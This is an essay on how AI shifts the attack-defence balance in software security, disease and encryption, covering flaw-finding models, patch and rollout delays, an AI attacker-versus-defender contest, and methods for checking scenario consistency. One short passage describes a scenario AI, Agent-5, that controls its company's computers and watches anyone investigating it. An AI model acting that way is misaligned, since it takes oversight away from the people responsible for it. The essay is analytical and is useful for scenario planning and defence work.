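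An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so a defender who leaves five out of 100 may still be vulnerable. If each side independently has a 0.95 chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. Both sides' chance of finding each flaw would have to rise to about 0.999 to bring that figure below 10%. The defender's eventual advantage may therefore arrive much later than the expected number of usable flaws suggests.

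Most attacks involve more than one step, however, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that each step gives defenders an opportunity to detect the intruder. Suppose an attacker has to get through three separate layers of defence, each with five flaws. With both sides at 0.1, the chance of a usable flaw in every layer is about 5%. It rises to 44% when both reach 0.5, then falls to 1% at 0.95. With a single layer of five flaws, the attacker's chance at 0.95 would be 22%.

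So the layers give the defender the advantage sooner, but only if they are separate. If a single stolen administrator password opens all three, the attacker effectively faces one layer. The Heartbleed flaw, discovered in 2014, let attackers read other users' private information directly from servers, with few further defences to overcome.

### Walls, missiles and drones

The same pattern can appear outside computing. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare it to a wall along a border: half a wall is worth much less than half of a whole one, because the invader goes around it. They identify four conditions that together are sufficient for the pattern:

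- A fully defended point is nearly always safe.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds somewhere, and fails if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target. If an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship and the ship fires ten interceptors, about two missiles get through, but if each side fires 1,000, about 200 do. The ship is in much more danger in the second case, even though the numbers on each side are still equal. The ship can't put up a wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

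Drones might be different, since a defensive swarm could hover around the thing it protects, coordinate closely and attack several intruders in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that large enough swarms would favour defence. A story in which both sides have millions of drones could therefore reasonably end either way, as long as its author decides whether defenders can fill the sky around what they protect.

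### What the simple formula assumes

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero days assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws during the period, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left. The model has only one round, and a flaw stops being a zero day as soon as the defender finds it. The illustration above also assumes that the defender fixes the flaw immediately. Some of these simplifications favour the attacker and others the defender.

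Correlation between the flaws each side finds helps the defender. If both sides run the same AI and it finds the same flaws for each, the defender can fix every flaw the attacker finds. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, describes a strong defensive AI that finds a million possible weaknesses and a weak offensive one that finds a thousand. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has no weaknesses left to exploit. But if both search at random among 1.1 million weaknesses, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the attacker about 91 that the defender missed. A scenario's author who gives the attacker a weaker AI therefore still has to decide whether it finds weaknesses that the defender's AI misses.

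New flaws help the attacker. If every software release adds 100 flaws and each side finds 95% of them, every release leaves the attacker about five usable flaws. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* distinguishes between speed and creativity. If a tool only speeds up the discovery of flaws that people would eventually have found, developers may be able to fix most of them before release. A more creative tool that never runs out of flaws to find may do more harm than good, because attackers keep getting new flaws to exploit and defenders have to keep fixing them.

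Several models from 2026 don't assume that flaws are fixed instantly. In Faghani's *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), AI finds real flaws faster than staff can repair them, and the backlog grows rapidly. In one test, Faghani simulated a network of 260 systems with a few heavily connected hubs, where AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. The risk score was 0.66 with repair capacity doubled, 0.83 with the connections between systems weakened by 60%, and 0.62 with both changes. Extra repair capacity made more difference in this test, although the paper's abstract stresses the value of separating systems. Faghani hasn't calibrated the model on a real company's records, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

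*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unfixed flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. In the model, making everything four times as fast, including the arrival of new flaws, leaves the queue the same length but raises successful exploits from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If only the defender fails to speed up, exploits rise to 13.23.

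Yun and colleagues conclude that matching the attacker's acceleration may not be enough. In their example, this is because AI also quadruples the supply of flaws. The defender can initially patch 2.5 flaws per unit of time, while 5 arrive. If AI quadrupled the patching rate and the arrival rate stayed at 5, the defender could patch 10 and would have capacity to spare, even against faster attackers. An author who expects AI to write most software should therefore say whether it writes safer code than people do, since this may matter more than which side has the better hacking tools.

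*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that delay may be worse than it looks, because in its model the number of attackers targeting a flaw can grow for as long as the flaw stays open.

It also treats finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks, so money spent on one may achieve little if the other is what limits the defender. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws but patched only 61%. Against an attacker who also finds 77%, that would leave 30 usable flaws in every 100, compared with 18 if the defender patched everything it found.

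### Advantages that don't come from technology

Lohn collected nine arguments for a lasting attacker's advantage in computer security and nine for a defender's, then considered how AI might change each. He doesn't try to say which side comes out ahead overall. These are the ones that matter most for scenarios:

| Side | Lasting advantage | What better AI might do to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | One successful campaign can be enough | Allow more attempts, so that each has to fail more often |
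| Attacker | Can choose the time and the target | Help attackers seize openings, but also help defenders close them |
| Attacker | Can use unreliable tools | Shrink the advantage, if AI can test whether a fix is safe |
| Attacker | Needs few approvals | Increase it, if approvals stay slow while everything else speeds up |
| Defender | Designs and owns the system | Let small organisations protect themselves as well as large ones do |
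| Defender | Can work openly and legally on its own machines | Let it run bigger models than an intruder could hide |
| Defender | Has more allies and a larger total budget | Spread each discovery to other defenders faster |
| Defender | Can keep backups and manual controls | Weaken it, if AI replaces the people who could take over |

Identical tools can still favour the attacker because defenders need them to be more reliable. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded airlines. A criminal whose software crashes can usually try again, although the failure may alert the victim. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders of critical services struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, and that attackers face no such constraint. If a scenario depends on this disadvantage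 for defenders, its author should consider whether such a standard would still be missing several years later.

Owning the software favours the defender. A company can scan a gigabyte of its own software with the largest model it can afford. An intruder would have to run the model on the victim's computers or send the data elsewhere, and either could give the intruder away. The defender doesn't have this advantage with open-source software, which an attacker can download and study on their own computers.

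The defender's advantages belong to whoever controls the system, and in some scenarios that is the attacker. Agent-5 doesn't have to break into OpenBrain's computers, because the company has put it in charge of them. It has legal access, plenty of computing power and a good view of anyone who tries to investigate it. People trying to stop it might have to behave like intruders. Arguments about hackers therefore don't automatically apply to an AI that already works inside the organisation.

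Attackers can also adapt to whatever defence they meet. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, separates two effects of an attacker's investment in AI: it makes attacks stronger, and it makes the defender's AI less effective. In Bono's model,

odds of a breach = original odds × attack strength / (1 + defence strength).

Suppose the original odds of a breach are 1 to 4 and the defence has a strength of 3. With an attack strength of 1, the chance of a breach is about 6%. Doubling the attack strength raises it to 11%. If the attacker also learns to evade the defence, halving the defence's strength to 1.5, the chance rises to 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an author can't treat a defence as a permanent reduction in risk.

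The more a defender has deployed, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it. Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and find weaknesses first. Bono thinks this can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because defenders must then make changes without disrupting the service.

Defenders may do better by sharing information. Bono finds that if a warning from one part of a network fully informs detection everywhere else, the attacker gains no structural advantage from having more places to attack. If no warning carries over and the defender spreads its effort ever more thinly, protection at each point can shrink to almost nothing. Warnings between organisations are a public good, so companies may spend too much on their own protection and too little on sharing. Two scenarios with identical technology could therefore end differently if the banks in only one of them warn each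 other about attacks.

### Software is easier to fix than people

Computer security is a misleading model for some other kinds of attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing dangerous research helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends largely on whether a good defence exists and how hard that defence is to spread.

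Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. A website's owner can protect every user at once by changing the site. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system, one building at a time.

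Some viruses are even harder to defend against, because an effective vaccine may not exist. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. Knowing how to make such a virus would help an attacker without giving defenders a cure. Nuclear technology favours the attacker even more, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. If two countries both get the bomb, they have equal technology and each can destroy the other's cities, though fear of retaliation may stop them.

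Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that many misuses of AI are more like these cases than like software flaws, because they exploit ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that habit overnight. A program that detects fake voices might help, but companies would have to monitor calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers could also train their AI against the detector. Researchers filtered the output of Grover, an AI that writes fake news, through its own detection system, and the remaining articles were harder to detect. Giving everyone the same detector can therefore help attackers evade it.

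This comparison slightly overstates how easy it is to defend software, since a patch that takes a week to write may take a hospital months to install. It may also understate how well people can defend against disease, since defenders don't always need to know which virus is coming. Buterin's air filters would work against many airborne germs, including new ones.

An epidemic also doesn't fit the rule that one success is enough. An intruder may gain a whole network through one unpatched computer, but infecting one person doesn't guarantee an epidemic. Defenders can stop a disease with incomplete coverage if it isn't too contagious, as the figures for Buterin's filters show. But they have to install physical protection and persuade people to use it, and they can't reverse deaths the way they can restore a computer from a backup.

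### What an explanation has to include

An attacker's structural advantages can explain why defenders lose with the same tools, but a scenario that gives only the attacker new technology needs a separate reason why defenders lack it. For example, a bank might lose money in 2031 because the attacker only has to succeed once, but that doesn't explain why the bank is still using software from 2026.

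For the asymmetry to count as explained, the scenario should state:

1. which capability one side has and the other lacks, and on what dates;
2. what causes the difference, and why that cause lasts as long as the plot needs it to;
3. whether the defender's delay comes from the access lag, build time or rollout time;
4. what the attacker has to achieve, and why the defenders' own advantages don't prevent it.

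The fourth item is needed because a real gap in technology may not matter. For example, an attacker with a much better AI still can't remotely open a valve that only turns by hand.

An author can explain in a few sentences why an attacker with equal technology has the advantage. For example, criminals and power companies could both get a new model in March 2030. The companies find most of their flaws by April, but safety rules allow them to install fixes only during the autumn shutdown. The criminals need only one flaw to reach the controls, and they attack in July. A reader could still ask why the regulator didn't allow an emergency shutdown in May, or why operators couldn't run the plants by hand, but the author would have something specific to defend.

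## How long do new AI capabilities take to protect anyone?

The power companies in that example got the new model on the same day as the criminals, but their plants were still vulnerable four months later. Researchers have measured some delays of this kind. They have good data on how quickly AI spreads, less complete data on how long people need to build a defence with it, and mostly older evidence on how slowly organisations install defences.

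### How far behind are the followers?

Developers sell access to their strongest models but rarely let anyone download them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reach similar capabilities later. The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well both kinds can hack. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

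Two tests produced that range. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders, so the test is a better guide to the gap between models than to the danger for a real company.

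Other groups get broadly similar results, though the lag depends on the test. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six overall. The research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag at four months on its general index in May 2026. For hacking alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October, when the newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private-test figure is probably more accurate, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

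Companies just behind the leaders can trail them by even less time. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored about the same as models Anthropic and OpenAI had released two months earlier, although the margins of error are wide.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index only 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was at 60.

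All these comparisons measure the lag from a model's release, but the company's own staff may have been using it for months by then. Epoch AI thinks the real lag may exceed four months for this reason, as Tech Jack Solutions reports. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight rival matches it in August, the published lag is four months, but the lag from completion is seven. The longer figure is the right one for a scenario like *AI 2027*, where the danger comes from an AI still inside the company that made it.

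Against ordinary criminals, however, the measured lag favours defenders. A bank can pay for the best closed model on its release date, while a gang that wants a model without safeguards may have to wait for an open one. AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. The lead isn't guaranteed, because some criminals will get round a closed model's safeguards and a state may train its own model or steal one. AISI also doesn't know how soon open models will match the large jumps of April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. Still, a scenario in which banks trail criminals by three years needs an explanation other than the normal spread of AI.

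### When can a small defender afford it?

A village clinic can't use a model it can't pay for. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest when a level of ability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to just under fivefold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold.

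If the price falls by a factor of f each year, then

years until affordable = ln(current price / budget) / ln(f).

Suppose a thorough AI search of a hospital's software costs $1 million today and the hospital can spend $10,000. The hospital could afford the search in about 22 months if the price falls 13-fold a year, or in nearly three years if it falls fivefold a year.

The true wait may be longer, because Roodman and Bye used tests of mathematics, science and games, where nobody has to check an answer before it affects a patient's records. One reader commented that the price of finished work also includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and probably falls much more slowly. Another suspected that AI companies are selling at a loss, in which case some of the price drop could reverse.

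Attackers also benefit from lower prices. At list prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. A September 2026 post on jyn.dev warns that almost anyone with some savings can now run a small version of GLM-5.3 day and night. That probably helps attackers more than the clinic, which runs one search and then needs someone to act on the results.

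### How quickly can AI build a defence?

Formal verification, or proving that a program meets its specification, used to be among the slowest defences to build. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, including some that people had missed for years.

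The proofs cover less than the phrase "123 secure libraries" suggests. A typical proof shows that, for any input up to a set size, single-threaded test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error. A library that passes could still send a password to the wrong person. The proofs are also limited to code compiled for RISC-V chips, which few desktop computers or servers use.

That last limit may not hold for long. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the chip family in most PCs and servers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The proof covers one program, and the project still combines AI with expert guidance.

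People also have to decide what to prove, however easy proofs become to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to write a formal description of one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. Their employer sells verification services, so it benefits if experts are still needed, but the point is sound. An AI can prove that a hospital's program never gives a patient more than the maximum dose only after someone tells it the maximum.

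A scenario set in 2028 shouldn't assume that it takes years to prove a small software library safe, but it could reasonably assume this for a whole hospital records system, because nobody has written down everything the system should do.

### A 15-minute contest

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 matches of 15 minutes each. In each match, two teams received identical computers with known kinds of weakness. Each team ran one AI agent to protect its own computer and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

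| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Attacker broke in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

On the loosest measure, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers. That advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped counting patches on machines where a service had gone down. Sometimes the defending agent had caused the failure itself, for instance by damaging the remote access settings. Service availability also decided eight of the 11 matches that had a winner, while attackers' captures decided the other three.

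The researchers found no significant difference between attack and defence on the two stricter measures. With 46 teams, that doesn't establish that the sides were equal, since even a gap of 13 to seven could be chance. The strictest measure is also harsh on defenders, because it fails any team that never patched anything, even if nobody got in. Attackers broke into 13 of the 46 computers, but only seven of the 33 that stayed free of intruders count as complete defences.

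A contest like this leaves out most of the delays that matter in a scenario. Both sides have the same model from the start, and a patch takes effect as soon as an agent writes it. A real defender might test the patch for a week, then spend months installing it on thousands of machines, while an attacker could spend those months looking for another way in. Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, is also now far behind the best models. The result is most useful as a warning about speed, because an AI that patches a hospital's computers in minutes may also turn some of them off.

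### A head start for Mozilla

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software first. jyn.dev describes the partners of Glasswing and a similar programme, Daybreak, as companies, foundations, governments and non-profits. The head start lasted about two months, until June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

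Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among those with early access. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws found during Mozilla's first evaluation of the model.

A reader of Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) called the claim's wording "diplomatic double speak". The count doesn't measure how many ways there are into someone's computer. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that Firefox runs each website in a separate sandbox, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox. Many of the 271 flaws may have been useless to an attacker on their own.

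It is also unclear how much early access helped Mozilla. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to more capable models and much better techniques for steering them and filtering out noise. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that anyone could buy, had already found 22 Firefox flaws in February, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, Glasswing helped mainly by keeping the model best at writing exploits away from attackers, and defenders could have done much of their searching with models already on sale.

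The lead over people who depend on open models lasted longer than two months. GLM-5.3 came out in August and was still the best open model for hacking in mid-October. Epoch AI estimates that it matched closed models from six or seven months earlier, which probably puts it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter warning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the model's weights for two weeks of tests with vetted security partners.

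### Every fix is a clue

A head start helps less against attackers who learn about a flaw from its fix. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can study a fix before users receive the update that contains it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* gives a median gap of 19 days for the fixes it examined. Writing an exploit used to take much of that time, but The Decoder reports that AI has cut this to hours. Attackers don't need the best model, either. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

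For these attacks the clock starts when the fix becomes public, so

window of exposure = rollout time − time to write and deliver the exploit.

This formula omits the defender's earlier access to a better model. The attacker still has to find victims, get the code to them and avoid detection, which may take longer than writing it.

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates automatically, users only have to restart it, and Mozilla now makes small releases roughly weekly instead of monthly. Even so, one reader of Schneier on Security realised on April 29, from the blog post about the 271 flaws, that they hadn't updated Firefox on their phone. The update had been out for two weeks, and the only benefit listed in its notes was "steady, smooth, and responsive" browsing.

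As defenders get better at finding flaws, they publish more fixes, and attackers can study each one. In a scenario, AI could therefore make users who are slow to install the fixes less safe for a while, even if the defenders have better AI than the attackers.

### The machines that people forget

Most organisations install security updates more slowly than browsers do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Firms don't always follow their policies, and some without such a policy may patch quickly, but the figure suggests a two-week rollout is unusual.

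Two attacks from 2017 illustrate how long some systems stay unpatched after a fix is available. Microsoft released a patch about two months before the WannaCry attack, but the attack still infected hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in English hospitals, and cost more than $4 billion. Staff at the credit agency Equifax began patching a flaw in its web software soon after a public warning on March 6 and thought they had finished within days, but they had missed one old application. Intruders entered through it on May 13, took records on about 148 million Americans and went unnoticed until the end of July.

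Equifax's managers didn't know what software they had. Auditors had told them years earlier to keep an accurate inventory and automate their updates, and they had done neither. More labour wouldn't have saved the company, because the patching itself took only days. An AI agent could probably have found the forgotten application in an afternoon, but the same managers would have had to give it access to their systems.

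*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that companies like this neglect security because they don't expect anyone to attack them, and spend heavily once someone does. Slow rollout of defences is therefore less plausible in a scenario after the third big attack than before the first. The worst delays would be at organisations that haven't been attacked yet, and cheap AI attacks would quickly reduce their number.

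The Decoder reports that Anthropic's researchers expect the greatest risk where updates are difficult or slow, as with medical devices, industrial controls and equipment with fixed maintenance windows. Better-equipped defenders can move faster. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

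### Protection from disease

AI speeds up the part of vaccine development that was already fast. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine nine weeks later. Regulators in Western countries didn't authorise one until December, because large trials took most of the year. By the end of 2021 more than half the world's people had received at least one dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had.

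International health bodies have set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Nobody has done this in a pandemic, so a writer who assumes the goal will be met should say what changed. A writer who assumes the 2020 pace for a plague in 2032 should also give a reason, since governments have already run trials in parallel and paid for factories in advance.

Disease surveillance spreads faster than vaccines, at least in rich countries. The United States began a national programme to test sewage for the Covid virus in September 2020 and had about 400 sites by early 2022. But those sites tested for a virus that scientists had already identified. The machines in Buterin's plan would sequence everything in the air, so a country would need different equipment and people who could interpret the results.

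Air cleaning has almost no build time, since anyone can buy a filter and plug it in today, but upgrading buildings causes delay. The engineering society ASHRAE published its first standard for controlling infectious aerosols indoors in 2023, more than three years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and ventilation systems often stay in place for 15 years or longer. No large country has equipped most of its buildings to control infectious aerosols, so nobody knows how quickly it could be done in an emergency.

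People can install filters before the attacker's weapon exists, which is an advantage over vaccines and patches. If a government starts a four-year rollout in 2027, the filters are in place by the time an attack comes in 2031. A scenario in which defenders begin only when people fall ill therefore depends on an assumption about politics as well as technology.

### Findings that almost nobody gets

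In the cases so far, defenders eventually get the technology. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had helped to find. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) did not announce a pause, but said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against new attacks. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

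Secrecy keeps the findings from criminals and also from nearly everyone who would have to repair the affected systems. A bank can't replace a weak method if it doesn't know which one is weak. Secrecy helps on balance if a small group uses the time to prepare replacements and nobody else makes the same discovery first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts the second condition. She supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026).

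According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, the NSA had known for years about the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack and told Microsoft only after hackers had obtained the agency's exploit. Users then had about two months to install the patch before the attack. Replacing an encryption method takes far longer. The US standards agency NIST published its first replacements for methods that quantum computers could break in 2024, and proposed that year to allow the old ones until 2035. If a leak revealed a practical attack on a common encryption method, defenders could learn of it the same day as attackers and still be exposed for years.

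### The delays by domain

The access figures in the table apply to defenders who need new AI. An entry of "none" assumes they can buy a closed model on the day it is released. The entries for medical devices and air cleaning are rough judgements, because nobody seems to have measured them well.

| Domain | Access lag | Build time | Rollout time | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
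| Browsers that update themselves | None, or 4–10 months with open models | Days to weeks | About 3 weeks, plus a restart | Good, but mostly from Firefox |
| Ordinary business software | None, or 4–10 months; up to 3 years if the price is too high | Days to weeks | 2 weeks to 5 months, longer for forgotten machines | Fair: one survey and two well-documented failures |
| Medical devices and industrial controls | As for business software | Weeks to months, including safety checks | Months to years | Weak |
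| Proofs for software libraries | None, or 4–10 months | Formerly years; now much less for small libraries and narrow properties | As slow as the products that use the library | New, and mostly from companies with something to sell |
| Vaccines | Hardly matters | About 11 months for Covid-19, mostly trials; the goal is 100 days | A further year to reach half the world | Good, but from one pandemic |
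| Disease surveillance | None for known diseases | Months | 1–2 years in a rich country | Fair for known viruses, weak for unknown ones |
| Air cleaning | None | None | Weeks for a room, years for a country | Weak |
| Encryption | Unknown while the findings are secret | Years for a new standard | Up to a decade | Official plans, not results |

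## How do other fields check scenarios for consistency?

A scenario can be inconsistent even if its author bases every delay in that table on good evidence. Climate researchers, military planners and intelligence analysts have long faced this problem, and some of their methods would work on AI scenarios with little change.

### Ruling out pairs that can't coexist

In a cross-consistency assessment, planners list the things that could vary in the future and give each one a few possible values. They then compare the values two at a time and drop every scenario that contains a pair that can't both hold. Several people seem to have invented such methods independently around 1970, according to the scenario researcher Weimer-Jehle.

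Checking pairs of values takes much less work than checking every full combination. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes a model of how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. It had five variables with three or four values each, which gives 768 possible combinations but only 144 pairs. Eight variables with four values each would give 65,536 combinations but only 448 pairs, and a small group could still check those pairs in a few days.

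The method exposed a contradiction in a model of Sweden's bomb shelter policy in the mid-1990s. One option was to build shelters only in the largest cities, and another was to give everyone in the country the same quality of shelter. The variables containing these options came from different documents, a feasibility study and a government programme, so someone who read only one would probably have missed the conflict. AI scenarios run a similar risk when the attacker's technology comes from forecasts of AI progress and the hospitals' technology comes from surveys of how hospitals work now.

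Ritchey separates logical contradictions, like the one about shelters, from pairs that people exclude because of what they know about the world, including the present state of technology. In a Japanese study of disaster planning, the planners excluded preventing earthquakes because nobody can do that yet. Exclusions like this can become outdated in a scenario about fast technological change. If an auditor in 2026 decides that a new virus and a vaccine within a month can't coexist, and applies this to a story set in 2032, the auditor builds the static-defender assumption into the check. Any exclusion that rests on current technology should therefore have a review date.

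Checking assumptions in pairs can also miss a conflict among three of them. A government might have enough engineers to protect any two of the power grid, the water supply and the hospitals, but not all three at once. A scenario in which it protects all three would pass every pairwise check, even though it is impossible.

### Which developments support one another?

Many bad scenarios contain nothing impossible. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, looks for scenarios in which everything pushes towards a change that never happens. Analysts choose the main variables and their possible states, as before. They then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every other one, using published research, experts or their own experience, as Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains. A scenario is consistent if each state in it has a combined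 score at least as high as that of any alternative state of the same variable.

An invented example shows how the two methods differ. A story set in 2031 has three variables: whether the best AI models are restricted or public, whether criminals use old or new AI, and whether hospitals use old or new AI. That makes eight combinations and 12 pairs of values. If criminals can't steal restricted models or build their own, they can't have new AI while the best models are restricted, so the pair check removes two of the eight combinations. The story in which the models are public, criminals use new AI and hospitals still use old AI is among the six that pass, because nothing makes it impossible.

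For the second method, the analyst must estimate how each fact would affect the others. The table scores the effect on the use of new AI from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The scores for old AI are the same with the signs reversed.

| If this is true | Criminals use new AI | Hospitals use new AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best models are restricted | −3 | −1 |
| The best models are public | +3 | +1 |
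| Criminals use old AI | – | −2 |
| Criminals use new AI | – | +2 |
| Hospitals use old AI | −1 | – |
| Hospitals use new AI | +1 | – |

Criminals get +3 because the models are public and −1 because old tools still work on badly defended hospitals. The total of +2 fits the story, in which criminals use new AI. Hospitals get +1 because they can buy the models too and +2 because criminals are attacking them with new AI. Their total is +3, but they use old AI in the story, so the story fails the consistency check.

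Only two of the eight combinations pass. Either the models are restricted and everyone uses old AI, or the models are public and everyone uses new AI. (Nothing in the table affects whether the models are public, so the example treats that as a decision somebody makes elsewhere.)

The author could make the story consistent by adding a rule that hospitals may not change certified software. If the rule scores −3, the hospitals' total falls to zero, and a tie counts as consistent. But the rule is now a fourth variable, so the author also has to score what acts on it. If criminals shut down a hospital every week, regulators will be under heavy pressure to suspend the rule, and the story might fail again. The method is attractive for AI scenarios mainly because an author who names a cause for the defenders' delay must also score what acts on that cause.

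Song, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency*, recommend cross-impact balance analysis for screening assumptions before they go into an energy model, but acknowledge that the results depend on which variables the analysts choose and how they score them. Scoring is especially hard for AI scenarios, because experts who disagree about whether a superintelligence could manipulate regulators will assign different scores, and the calculation can't determine who is right.

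### What the climate panel left out

The best-known test of this kind concerns the emissions scenarios that the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, published in 2000. Climate researchers relied on these scenarios for years. They were built around four storylines. One, for example, describes a divided world where countries look after themselves and technology spreads slowly, and another describes a world where countries grow more alike.

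Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored these storylines with cross-impact balance analysis. They also used the method to construct a very large number of other combinations and rank them by consistency. The four storylines varied widely in consistency. More importantly, the panel's set underrepresented futures with very carbon-intensive development.

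Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes an earlier stage of the work in more detail. The panel had presented its scenarios as equally plausible, but Schweizer found that some futures with emissions that might exceed any in the set were perfectly consistent, and remained so when she changed individual scores. The scenarios with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions were much more consistent if she assumed stronger global environmental policy. She thinks projections have tended to miss important futures by staying too close to current trends.

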